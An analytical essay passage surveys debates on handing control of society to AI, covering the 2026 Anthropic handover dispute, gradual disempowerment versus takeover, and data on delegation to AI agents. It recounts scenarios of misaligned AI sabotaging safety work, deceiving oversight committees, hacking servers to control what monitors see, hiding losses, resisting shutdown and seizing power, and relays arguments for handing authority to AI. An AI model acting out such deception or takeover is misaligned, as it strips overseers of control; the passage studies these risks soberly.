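In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander describes government as a service that AI might one day automate. On this view, citizens want safe streets and honest courts and need not mind whether humans provide them, just as passengers who want to arrive on time need not mind whether a human is driving.

Alexander describes several possible arrangements, and Teslo thinks he favors the fifth, which he calls "God". In it, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

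This is a much larger step than automating a service, because "God" would also let AI decide what the service is for. A voter might gladly let an AI system collect taxes but refuse to let it decide what the taxes are for.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also includes handover. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the scenario and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover yet written.

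In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. That is more than twice the pace that Growiec and Prettner expect. A "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains, so the average person's wealth grows about as much. But people can be rich without having any influence, as Whittlestone pointed out about a basic income.

### The decline of the aristocracy

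A more modest argument for giving up power, which doesn't assume a godlike AI, compares humanity's future with the aristocracy's past. Landowning families lost much of their relative power as industry grew, and few people now regret it. Many aristocrats still lived better than their ancestors because the whole economy was growing, and millions of other people gained too.

AI systems with their own aims might trade peacefully with people under laws that protect everyone's property. If those systems have interests that matter morally, their gains count too.

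Suppose people own 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems own the rest. People's wealth grows by 4% a year and the AI systems' by 6%. After 200 years, people are about 2,500 times richer, but their share has fallen to 17%, so they have lost most of their economic power even though no one took anything from them.

The comparison is weakest where it relies on the law to protect the 17%. Its defenders note that retired people live off their savings without working, and that the law protects each of us from a society that could easily overpower us. But the people who uphold the law also rely on it. AI systems strong enough to rewrite it might have no such reason to keep it, and humans might be unable to make them, just as chimpanzees could not have stopped humans from taking their forests by passing a law.

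Aristocrats also lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air, and the change still went very badly for them in revolutionary France and Russia. The comparison shows that a group can lose relative power and still flourish, but it gives much less reason to expect that people would flourish under AI systems they could not restrain.

### The argument from better decisions

The central argument for handover is that if an AI system makes better decisions than people by people's own standards, and people can know this, then refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. Supporters often start with self-driving cars, according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. If such cars would halve road deaths in a country with 40,000 a year, each year of refusal would mean 20,000 avoidable deaths. The same reasoning could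 apply to hospitals, disaster planning and eventually government.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the fullest defense of handing over control. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog expects future AI systems to be wiser and kinder than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. The author also expects them to be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that move too quickly for human governments.

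This argument also counts against keeping a human veto. Giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not make Carlsen play better. Bentham's Bulldog argues that limiting AI to giving advice would not help either, because people would probably ignore the advice they most needed, such as to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand power to AI yet. AI systems would first have to show that they have no hidden motives, are good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences and will change their minds for good reasons. They would also need to be far more intelligent than people and to have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company.

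The lives lost by refusing to hand over control are at most a reason to do it eventually, and only if people can measure the risk very precisely. As an invented example, suppose an AI government would save 10 million lives a year, but a mistaken handover would kill all 8 billion people. Another year of testing would then save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a mistake by more than one in 800. Early on, almost any useful test would do that. Later, if a year of tests lowered the risk by less, waiting would lose more lives on average than it saved.

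Some of Bentham's Bulldog's other estimates would justify far more haste. The author guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. A world that nobody steers toward any moral goal, which the author expects if people keep control, would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best world's value. If these figures are taken literally, a 2% chance of the best world is worth more than a certainty of the unsteered one, even if the other 98% is extinction. Bentham's Bulldog does not draw this conclusion and wants strong evidence of alignment before a handover. But the author allows an exception if the alternative to handover is worse, and by these estimates most alternatives would look worse.

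### How anyone could know

Self-driving cars are easy to judge because people can count crashes and everyone agrees that fewer are better. A constitution is harder to judge because a bad one might take a century to cause harm, and people would disagree about whether the results were harmful.

Bentham's Bulldog would look for evidence of an AI's motives in good behavior in important situations where it could have misbehaved, or in research that can read its motives from its inner workings. The first kind of evidence has the weakness MIRI sees in any test of a system that does not yet have real power. A handover raises *w* in the earlier inequality to nearly 1, and no trial beforehand can reproduce that. Reading the AI's motives directly would avoid this problem, if researchers could do it reliably.

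Bentham's Bulldog adds that in 500 years we will either know that we have solved alignment or be dead. That knowledge would come too late for anyone who has to decide before the handover.

Even a perfectly honest AI would need some standard for a good decision. In one possible future, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100, on a scale where zero is a life barely worth living. In another, a trillion people each have a welfare of 2. Under totalism, the view that only the sum of welfare matters, the larger population is twice as good. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, each of the trillion lives counts as −3, so the larger population is worse than having no people.

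Bentham's Bulldog uses this disagreement to argue that people will probably never get the answer right by themselves, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than they are. But philosophers have not agreed on which theory is right, so they could judge how well the AI argues but not whether its conclusions are correct.

This proposal is also in tension with the simple argument. Bentham's Bulldog expects the AI's most radical advice to go against what people want, in which case the AI is not deciding better by people's own current standards. Bentham's Bulldog answers that you have a reason to follow the values you would hold if you had thought more carefully, just as you have a reason not to drink from a poisoned glass even if you don't know about the poison. That seems right as far as it goes, but nobody can check moral advice the way someone who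 doubts a warning about poison can have the glass tested.

### Consent and the way back

Teslo asks at what point most of humanity would get to consent to handing control to AI, and what democracy could mean afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and every generation hands it to the next. People could also give votes to digital minds, meaning AI systems that can be harmed or benefited. These might soon outnumber humans and would then make most decisions by ordinary democratic means.

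However, voters can remove a representative, and the next generation consists of their children. If digital minds could vote, a company able to copy a loyal voter a billion times could also win any election. Someone would have to limit who may create voters, and whoever set the limit would hold much of the power.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that companies or governments might build the trusted AI to serve themselves. One remedy would be an international project. Another would be to require AI systems from Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it takes effect. If each system had an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand, but that chance could be close to 10% if the flaw came from training methods that all three companies used.

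Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Since most people care little about distant galaxies, they would give up almost nothing they wanted. This resembles Bales's scenario of a flourishing Earth in an AI-run galaxy. But people would depend on the stronger party to keep its side of the deal, as with the aristocrats' property.

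Some people favor a temporary handover. An AI government could serve a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to continue, or the law could let a constitutional convention take power back. Such a clause would work well against an AI that meant well but governed badly, but not against one determined to stay, since people would have only formal authority over it. People would also need to remember how to govern. After 20 years of AI government, a parliament might be as unprepared to take back control as the grid company's managers.

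Bentham's Bulldog points out that leaving people in charge is risky too, because humans have kept terrible institutions going for centuries. But those institutions depended on mortal rulers and on people who could refuse orders.

### Whether self-government matters in itself

Even if all of these problems were solved, and an AI governed better and kept everyone safe, some people would still object. Parents might run their grown daughter's life better than she does, choosing a safer job and a kinder husband for her, but most of us would think she had lost something important.

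Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation matters only for its results, and notes that nobody wants a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. Even if participation has value of its own, the author thinks the interests of vast numbers of digital minds could outweigh it. This argument depends on whether such minds would have feelings, but the author thinks even a low probability that they would is enough, because there could be so many of them.

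In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou objects to the idea that an AI could act for humanity. Zhou argues that even one person has competing wishes, so there is no single human will for an AI to serve. Zhou adds that any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to resist it. Zhou, whose daughter is about to be born, states for the record, "I do not consent."

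Democracies also overrule people, but the losers of an election can hope to win the next one. Zhou's objection is therefore strongest against Alexander's "God", which would permanently end political competition. It is weaker against an arrangement that kept elections and many rival AI systems, although Zhou would presumably still dislike it.

### Inevitability and the lack of an alternative

Much of the support for handing control to AI comes from people who don't especially want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticizes their fatalism in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He adapted the essay from a lecture at Harvard and says the views are his own, not necessarily his employer's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), the lecture claimed that the AI industry largely accepts a future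 in which machines run companies and governments. People in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Ball argues against inevitability on the grounds that forecasters have been wrong about speed. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about jobs but weaker evidence about control, because people can keep their jobs while handing decisions to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect good years before the harm. Ball also concedes that he could be wrong. He thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

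His distinction between a forecast and a recommendation is still useful. Bentham's Bulldog writes that in the long run people probably won't make most important decisions whatever happens, and that the real choice is what kind of AI will. If that forecast is right, it is a good reason to care about the AI's character, but it doesn't show that people would be better off under the AI's rule. If enough people believe the forecast, they may also stop looking for ways to keep control.

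Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), shares other opponents' dislike of handover but says they offer no stable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but notes that it would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. The only alternative Mowshowitz can find that is less bad than handover is not building superintelligence.

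This complaint is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. But someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions will change slowly can reasonably answer that nobody needs a complete plan yet.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Axios published Madison Mills's report about Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. This is a secondhand account of some employees' views, not company policy. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

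Mills also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said society would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake, though people would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. But he has also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, which conflicts with the argument that AI should have control wherever it makes better ones.

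Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

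Amodei answered Axios the same day, writing that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it can be right to let it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

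Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one writer's estimate, not a survey result. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic. According to Castro, Amodei did point to essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, so the remarks he left unaddressed are presumably those Axios had quoted.

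Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly. The closest thing to a contrary statement was a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Mowshowitz doubts the company fully approved it. The published evidence favors Mowshowitz's view of Amodei himself. Axios could still be right about Amodei's employees, because a chief executive's denial is weak evidence of what the staff believe.

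Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to draw. When an AI system decides which districts lose power during a shortage, the grid company sees an engineering task, but residents who lose power may reasonably see it as governing. An AI system that distributed a country's resources would be governing by almost anyone's definition. A country could refuse to vote for a handover and still give AI systems so many separate tasks that its government had little left to decide.

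## Whether either pathway depends on the other

A country that gave most of its decisions to AI might still be safe if every system did what its users wanted, and a hostile AI system might be harmless if nobody had given it anything important to do. If both are true, delegation and takeover are dangerous only in combination, and ranking them makes little sense. Most writers, however, treat them as alternatives. Jedlička, for instance, contrasts gradual disempowerment with sudden takeover.

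### Four ways to run a bank

Suppose a country's national bank, which holds most people's savings and lends to most farms and shops, uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The AI may or may not be aligned with the bank's directors. The bank may also keep or remove the humans accountable for lending, a credit committee of experienced bankers.

| | Accountable humans kept | Accountable humans removed |
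| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI aligned** | The AI makes mistakes, and people can find and correct them | The AI would obey a correction, but nobody knows what to order |
| **AI misaligned** | The AI hides what it is doing, and people may or may not catch it | The AI pursues its own aims, and nobody is checking |

Most people would want the bank to have both an aligned AI and a working committee. In this case, the directors have told the AI to keep losses below 2%, so after a drought it recommends ending loans to farms in one region. The committee sees that the farms will recover if they can buy seed, and raises the loss limit for a year.

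Now suppose the directors have dismissed the committee to save money. The AI still follows the 2% rule, and after each dry year it lends to fewer farms. This drives people out of the countryside, which the directors would regret if they knew, but they see only a healthy loss rate. This is a passive loss of control, since the AI would lend to the farms if anyone told it to.

A misaligned AI might aim only to report low losses. It could lend failing businesses money to repay their old loans, so that no loss appears. If the bank has kept its committee, someone reading the files may notice that the same firms keep borrowing to pay old debts. But the AI may be better at hiding the pattern than the committee is at finding it, in which case the bank suffers an active loss of control despite keeping the committee.

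If the AI is misaligned and the directors have removed the committee, the losses can grow unnoticed until the bank fails. The AI hardly needs to hide them, because no one is left who might look for them.

Kulveit and colleagues' theory implies that a whole society could end up like the bank with a faithful AI and no committee. But if the argument about power-seeking is right, keeping the committee might not be enough to keep humans in control.

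### Would a loyal AI warn people?

Oddly, the faithful AI never mentions the farms. It has more information about the bank's lending than anyone, and a good adviser would tell the directors that their rule was having effects they would hate.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this objection about society as a whole. Davidson argues that if developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable AI assistants to warn them when their policies are heading for disaster. He also argues that these leaders should be able to reach an agreement, because only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies.

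Davidson also doubts that people would lose their economic power, because they would still own the machines even if AI put an end to human wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

Davidson concludes in these notes, which he calls very rough, that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

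Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replied to Davidson that the objection works if an aligned AI is one that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He thinks it fails if the AI merely does what its developer wants and approves of. The bank's AI, for example, is aligned with the directors, but nobody asked it to serve the farmers.

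### Good advice that nobody can afford to take

Even a truthful warning may not change the incentive to delegate. If a foreign rival has dismissed its credit committee, the national bank's AI could be right to tell the directors both that soon nobody will understand the banking system and that they will lose customers if they keep their committee.

Davidson expects a small number of powers that deal with each other repeatedly to escape this trap, and game theory supports him up to a point. Recall the two firms that ran water plants, and suppose each now promises to keep its review for as long as the other does, and to drop it permanently if the other cheats. With the earlier figures, a firm that cheats gains $2.5 million in the first year and loses $0.5 million in every later year. If it values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today, it has no reason to cheat when

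2.5 ≤ 0.5(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 0.5·*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

This requires *δ* to be at least 5/6, so the firm must value next year's dollar at 83 cents or more. Most firms are that patient. But if the rival needs three years to notice the cheating, the figure rises to 94 cents. A firm close to bankruptcy or a government that expects a war may not be that patient.

AI could make such agreements easier by detecting cheating sooner, or harder by concealing it. In a comment on Mowshowitz's essay about gradual disempowerment, one of the researchers behind the original paper says the empirical crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The researcher imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be first to make a threat they could not take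 back. The researcher is not certain that aligned AI would fail here.

When Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view, he adds that to check whether another country's AI would keep a promise, an AI would have to inspect that system's code and training data, which the country might refuse to reveal.

This reply holds even without misaligned AI, as long as rivals cannot verify each other's promises. But it shows only that agreement could fail, and Davidson may still be right that so few parties would usually agree.

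### Whom the loyal systems serve

Another reply is that most AI systems will not work for ordinary people. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes that everyone has a loyal personal AI assistant. Companies and states could still afford much more AI. Someone who sues a bank today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human and sometimes lose. A customer relying on a cheap model would probably do worse against the best model a bank could buy.

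Kulveit adds that a company can design its systems to share information and work together, while a million customers' assistants serve people with different wishes. One reader objected that personal assistants could also coordinate, and better than people do now. That seems right for simple goals. A million assistants might organize a mass withdrawal from the bank in an afternoon, but they would find it harder to agree on a new banking law. Kulveit thinks personal assistants would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their power.

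So citizens could lose influence to institutions even if every AI system were loyal. To show that all humans would lose influence, Kulveit has to explain why the people in charge of those institutions would lose it too. He argues that leaders often serve the organizations they nominally lead. For instance, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the monarch, who once had a lot of influence over how it was spent and now has almost none.

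Another commenter replied that British kings lost power partly through force. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. The commenter is right that this history looks more like a takeover followed by a series of surrenders than like gradual disempowerment.

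Kulveit's argument is stronger when he asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may come to approve decisions that they no longer make, which could leave nobody in charge. But Davidson asks why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's instructions. If the AI instead serves the president personally, the country is moving toward a dictatorship, which is the concentration of power that Davidson already fears.

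### What happens to owners

Kulveit argues that people who live on investments or taxes instead of wages depend more heavily on the state to protect them. Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true. A share in the national bank, for example, is an entry in a register that has value because courts and police will act against anyone who ignores it. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, unlike an investor with no useful skills.

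Mowshowitz also rejects the assumption that people will own and therefore control every AI. He expects many people to set up systems that act on their own, because such systems are more efficient. But efficiency doesn't require anyone to give up ownership. As Davidson points out, an owner could let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still collect the profits.

If the police are obedient AI systems, someone still commands them. A government could use them to seize the bank from its shareholders, but then members of the government would control it. The reply about enforcement therefore explains how most people could lose everything, but it does much less to explain how the last few powerful people could.

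People might choose to give up control. One participant in the discussion suggests that someone could accept a hundred years of wealth and power on the condition that an AI then takes over the estate and does as it pleases. If many people made such deals, others might have to make them too to keep up. Nobody in this scenario has a disloyal AI, so it is an exception to Davidson's claim, but it requires many powerful people to care very little about what happens after their century ends.

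Davidson also suggests that companies might know how to build truthful AI and still not sell it, because customers prefer to be flattered. The bank's directors would then buy a flattering adviser, which would tell them that everything was fine. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected. But a flattering adviser doesn't serve the directors' real interests, so this scenario lacks the loyal AI that the original objection relied on.

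On balance, aligned AI would make it much less likely that every human loses power, because it would warn people who still have power and give them a means of acting on the warning. It would offer far less protection to people without power.

### What people gave away in *AI 2027*

Delegation could also make a takeover easier. Each new permission can raise *w*, the AI's chance of winning in the earlier inequality, without changing its goal. The bank's misaligned AI could do more harm if it also ran payments, guarded the bank's computers and wrote the reports for the government.

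*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of this kind. By September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it does not try to escape. The company will let it help design its successor as long as it seems trustworthy, and it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

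OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of much of its cybersecurity, because the company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is the best hacker available. The staff can barely follow Agent-4's research, so they rely on older, weaker AI systems to watch it. Those systems find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. The safety team wants to stop using it, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to continue.

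Its successor, Agent-5, then shows the committee convincing but misleading evidence that it is safe. It wins more autonomy and becomes an adviser to senior officials, who come to depend on it both for their work and as a close friend. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. Over the next two years governments let AI into the armed forces and give it special zones in which to build robots and factories. In 2030 an AI system kills nearly everyone, and by then nobody can stop it.

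Access, dependence and lost skill all help the AI in this story. In the alternative ending, two committee members change their votes and the company slows down. It cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4 is equally misaligned in both endings, so the decision to keep relying on it makes a large difference within the scenario.

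A story can show that this sequence is internally consistent, but not that a real committee would have so much influence. The safer ending also leaves a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of superintelligent systems, which brings back the danger of a few people holding nearly all the power.

### A system that needs very little

People who fear a sudden takeover can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would not have to wait for permission. *AI 2027* partly supports this. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a system as capable as Agent-4 could probably find flaws in the servers it runs on and take control of some of them. It might then control what the people monitoring it saw on their screens. They think it could also escape from the data center, but that the risk of discovery would usually make this a bad plan.

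On this view, the bank could deny its AI access to the payment system, and the AI might break in anyway. Withholding permission does little if the system's security fails. The agents that got into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 also had no permission.

Physical power is harder to obtain by hacking. Agent-5 is already far more intelligent than any person, but it decides to wait because people still lead in physical capabilities and control things like nuclear weapons. An AI could try to get around this by paying people to work for it, deceiving them or designing a biological weapon. Each would need less help than governments give Agent-5, but most would need some, if only from people who did not know what they were helping with.

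How much delegation a takeover requires depends on how capable the AI is. A system slightly better than people at most things would need a great deal of access, and probably a society that could not easily do without it, as in Christiano's "bang" scenario. A superintelligence of the kind MIRI describes might need only a computer to run on and a few people to talk to. People would have given it these things, but every AI in use has them, so counting them as delegation would make the term useless.

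### Selection without a plan

The cases so far have each involved a decision, such as a committee relaxing its oversight or an AI making a plan. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how AI systems could gain influence without anyone intending it. Hendrycks expects many systems to spread gradually and compete, and he doubts the older picture of one AI escaping from a laboratory and suddenly controlling the world.

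The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because banks will adapt AI to their own needs, developers will base new versions on old ones, and customers will copy whatever works best.

Suppose one bank tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable but illegal things that the first must refuse. If the second bank earns more, other banks will copy it.

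Selection could also favor systems that are hard to remove. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a country's banks use AI that is woven into payroll, payments and customer accounts, while the rest use AI that they could replace in a day. Each year banks drop 5% of the entrenched systems and 20% of the easily replaced ones, and they fill the gaps by copying the surviving systems in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of entrenched to replaceable systems is then multiplied each year by

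0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19.

After 20 years, the entrenched systems' share has risen from 10% to about 78%. This happens without any bank trying to make its AI permanent or any AI resisting removal.

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread at people's expense, even if the system doesn't intend this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AI that helps people build smarter systems that are harder to understand. That stretches the idea far, because the people asked for the help, but the example describes how people's control could shrink even if every system did as it was told.

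Hendrycks thinks selection would eventually favor systems that deceive their overseers, or persuade them that an easy off switch makes the service less reliable, because those systems would last longer. A process that began with harmless differences between products could therefore end with AI that opposes human control.

The obvious objection is that people do the selecting. They bred dogs to be useful and mostly obedient, and a regulator could require every bank to be able to replace its AI within a day. Selection would then remove entrenched systems instead of favoring them. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the kind of selection he describes. His argument is strongest where buyers care mainly about performance and no authority covers all of them. The two water companies got into trouble under the same conditions.

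### Given or taken

People clearly gave control away at the bank, where the AI was faithful but no committee oversaw it. At the power grid, the AI just as clearly took control, because it ignored a fully staffed control room.

*AI 2027* includes both delegation and takeover, but the two can still be told apart. The committee had honest warnings about Agent-4 and voted to continue, so it gave away that part of its control. It later granted Agent-5 more freedom because of misleading evidence. That part counts as takeover, just as someone who signs over a house because of forged documents is the victim of a theft.

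The risk of catastrophe cannot be divided into separate shares for misalignment and delegated authority. Suppose the risk is 50% if a misaligned AI has broad authority, but 5% if just one of those conditions holds. Fixing the misalignment would remove 45 percentage points of risk, and so would withdrawing the authority. Those reductions add up to 90 points, although the total risk was only 50%.

In other cases people could not tell whether they gave control away or an AI took it. For example, the bank's AI might recommend its own wider use slightly more often than a neutral adviser would. It may be seeking influence, or it may have learned that directors like confident proposals. The directors would see the same advice either way, so they could tell which explanation was right only by examining the system's aims.

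Banks kept the entrenched systems because replacing them was inconvenient, and the ones that remained were the most inconvenient to replace. After 20 years the banks cannot get rid of them, though nobody decided to give them control and no AI tried to take it. Examining the systems' aims would therefore not explain how they became entrenched.

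## Evidence that humans are losing their part in decisions

Widespread use of AI does not by itself show that humans are losing control, though people often cite it as evidence. A grid company can use AI heavily and still run its own grid. Its engineers use AI when they ask a chatbot to summarize weather reports, and they delegate a decision when they let an AI system schedule repairs without asking them. They lose effective control only if they can no longer spot a bad schedule or replace it with a good one. Researchers have good data on use, some data on delegation, and very little on loss of control.

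### Firms that use AI

The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that 20.2% of firms in member countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. The figure was 52% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones. In the United States, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same survey, gives a share of 24.6% by early October 2026.

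These numbers depend heavily on the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". As the programmer Simon Willison shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the share of firms with at least 250 employees that answered yes was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% the following February. Much of that jump may come from the new wording. The later rise to 40.7% in October 2026 does not, because the question stayed the same. (It has since changed again. After an executive order, the survey now asks firms about "Super Intelligence".)

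High adoption is also weak evidence about who makes decisions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks.

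Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. In July 2026, 20% of 1,106 employed adults reported that AI now did most or all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none. But this doesn't necessarily mean that they decide less than before. If a manager used to trust an analyst's spreadsheet and now trusts an AI system's, the analyst, rather than the manager, has lost a part in the work.

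### What people let agents do

The most detailed figures on delegation come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, reads and changes files and runs commands on a user's computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

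By default, Claude Code asks permission before it acts. New users turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing information. But the figures don't show how many mistakes went by without an interruption.

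Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. Claude made these classifications and could not detect whether a person checked the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or ministries.

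Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and explains why the company built software to make many of these approvals instead. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 70, which gives the same 93% approval rate. If those 70 were the only harmful requests, the user supervised perfectly, but if 300 were harmful, the user let at least 230 through.

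AI companies now delegate most of their own programming to AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google's figure for new code was 75% in April, though its engineers still had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Such claims need care. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was closer to 50%.

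People can also stop writing code themselves and still decide what to build. A more relevant number may be the 26% of its AI research and development work that Anthropic said Claude "leads" in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). How much authority this gives Claude depends on what the company counts as leading.

### Code that no colleague reviews

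Programmers normally submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

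The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused it.

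The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

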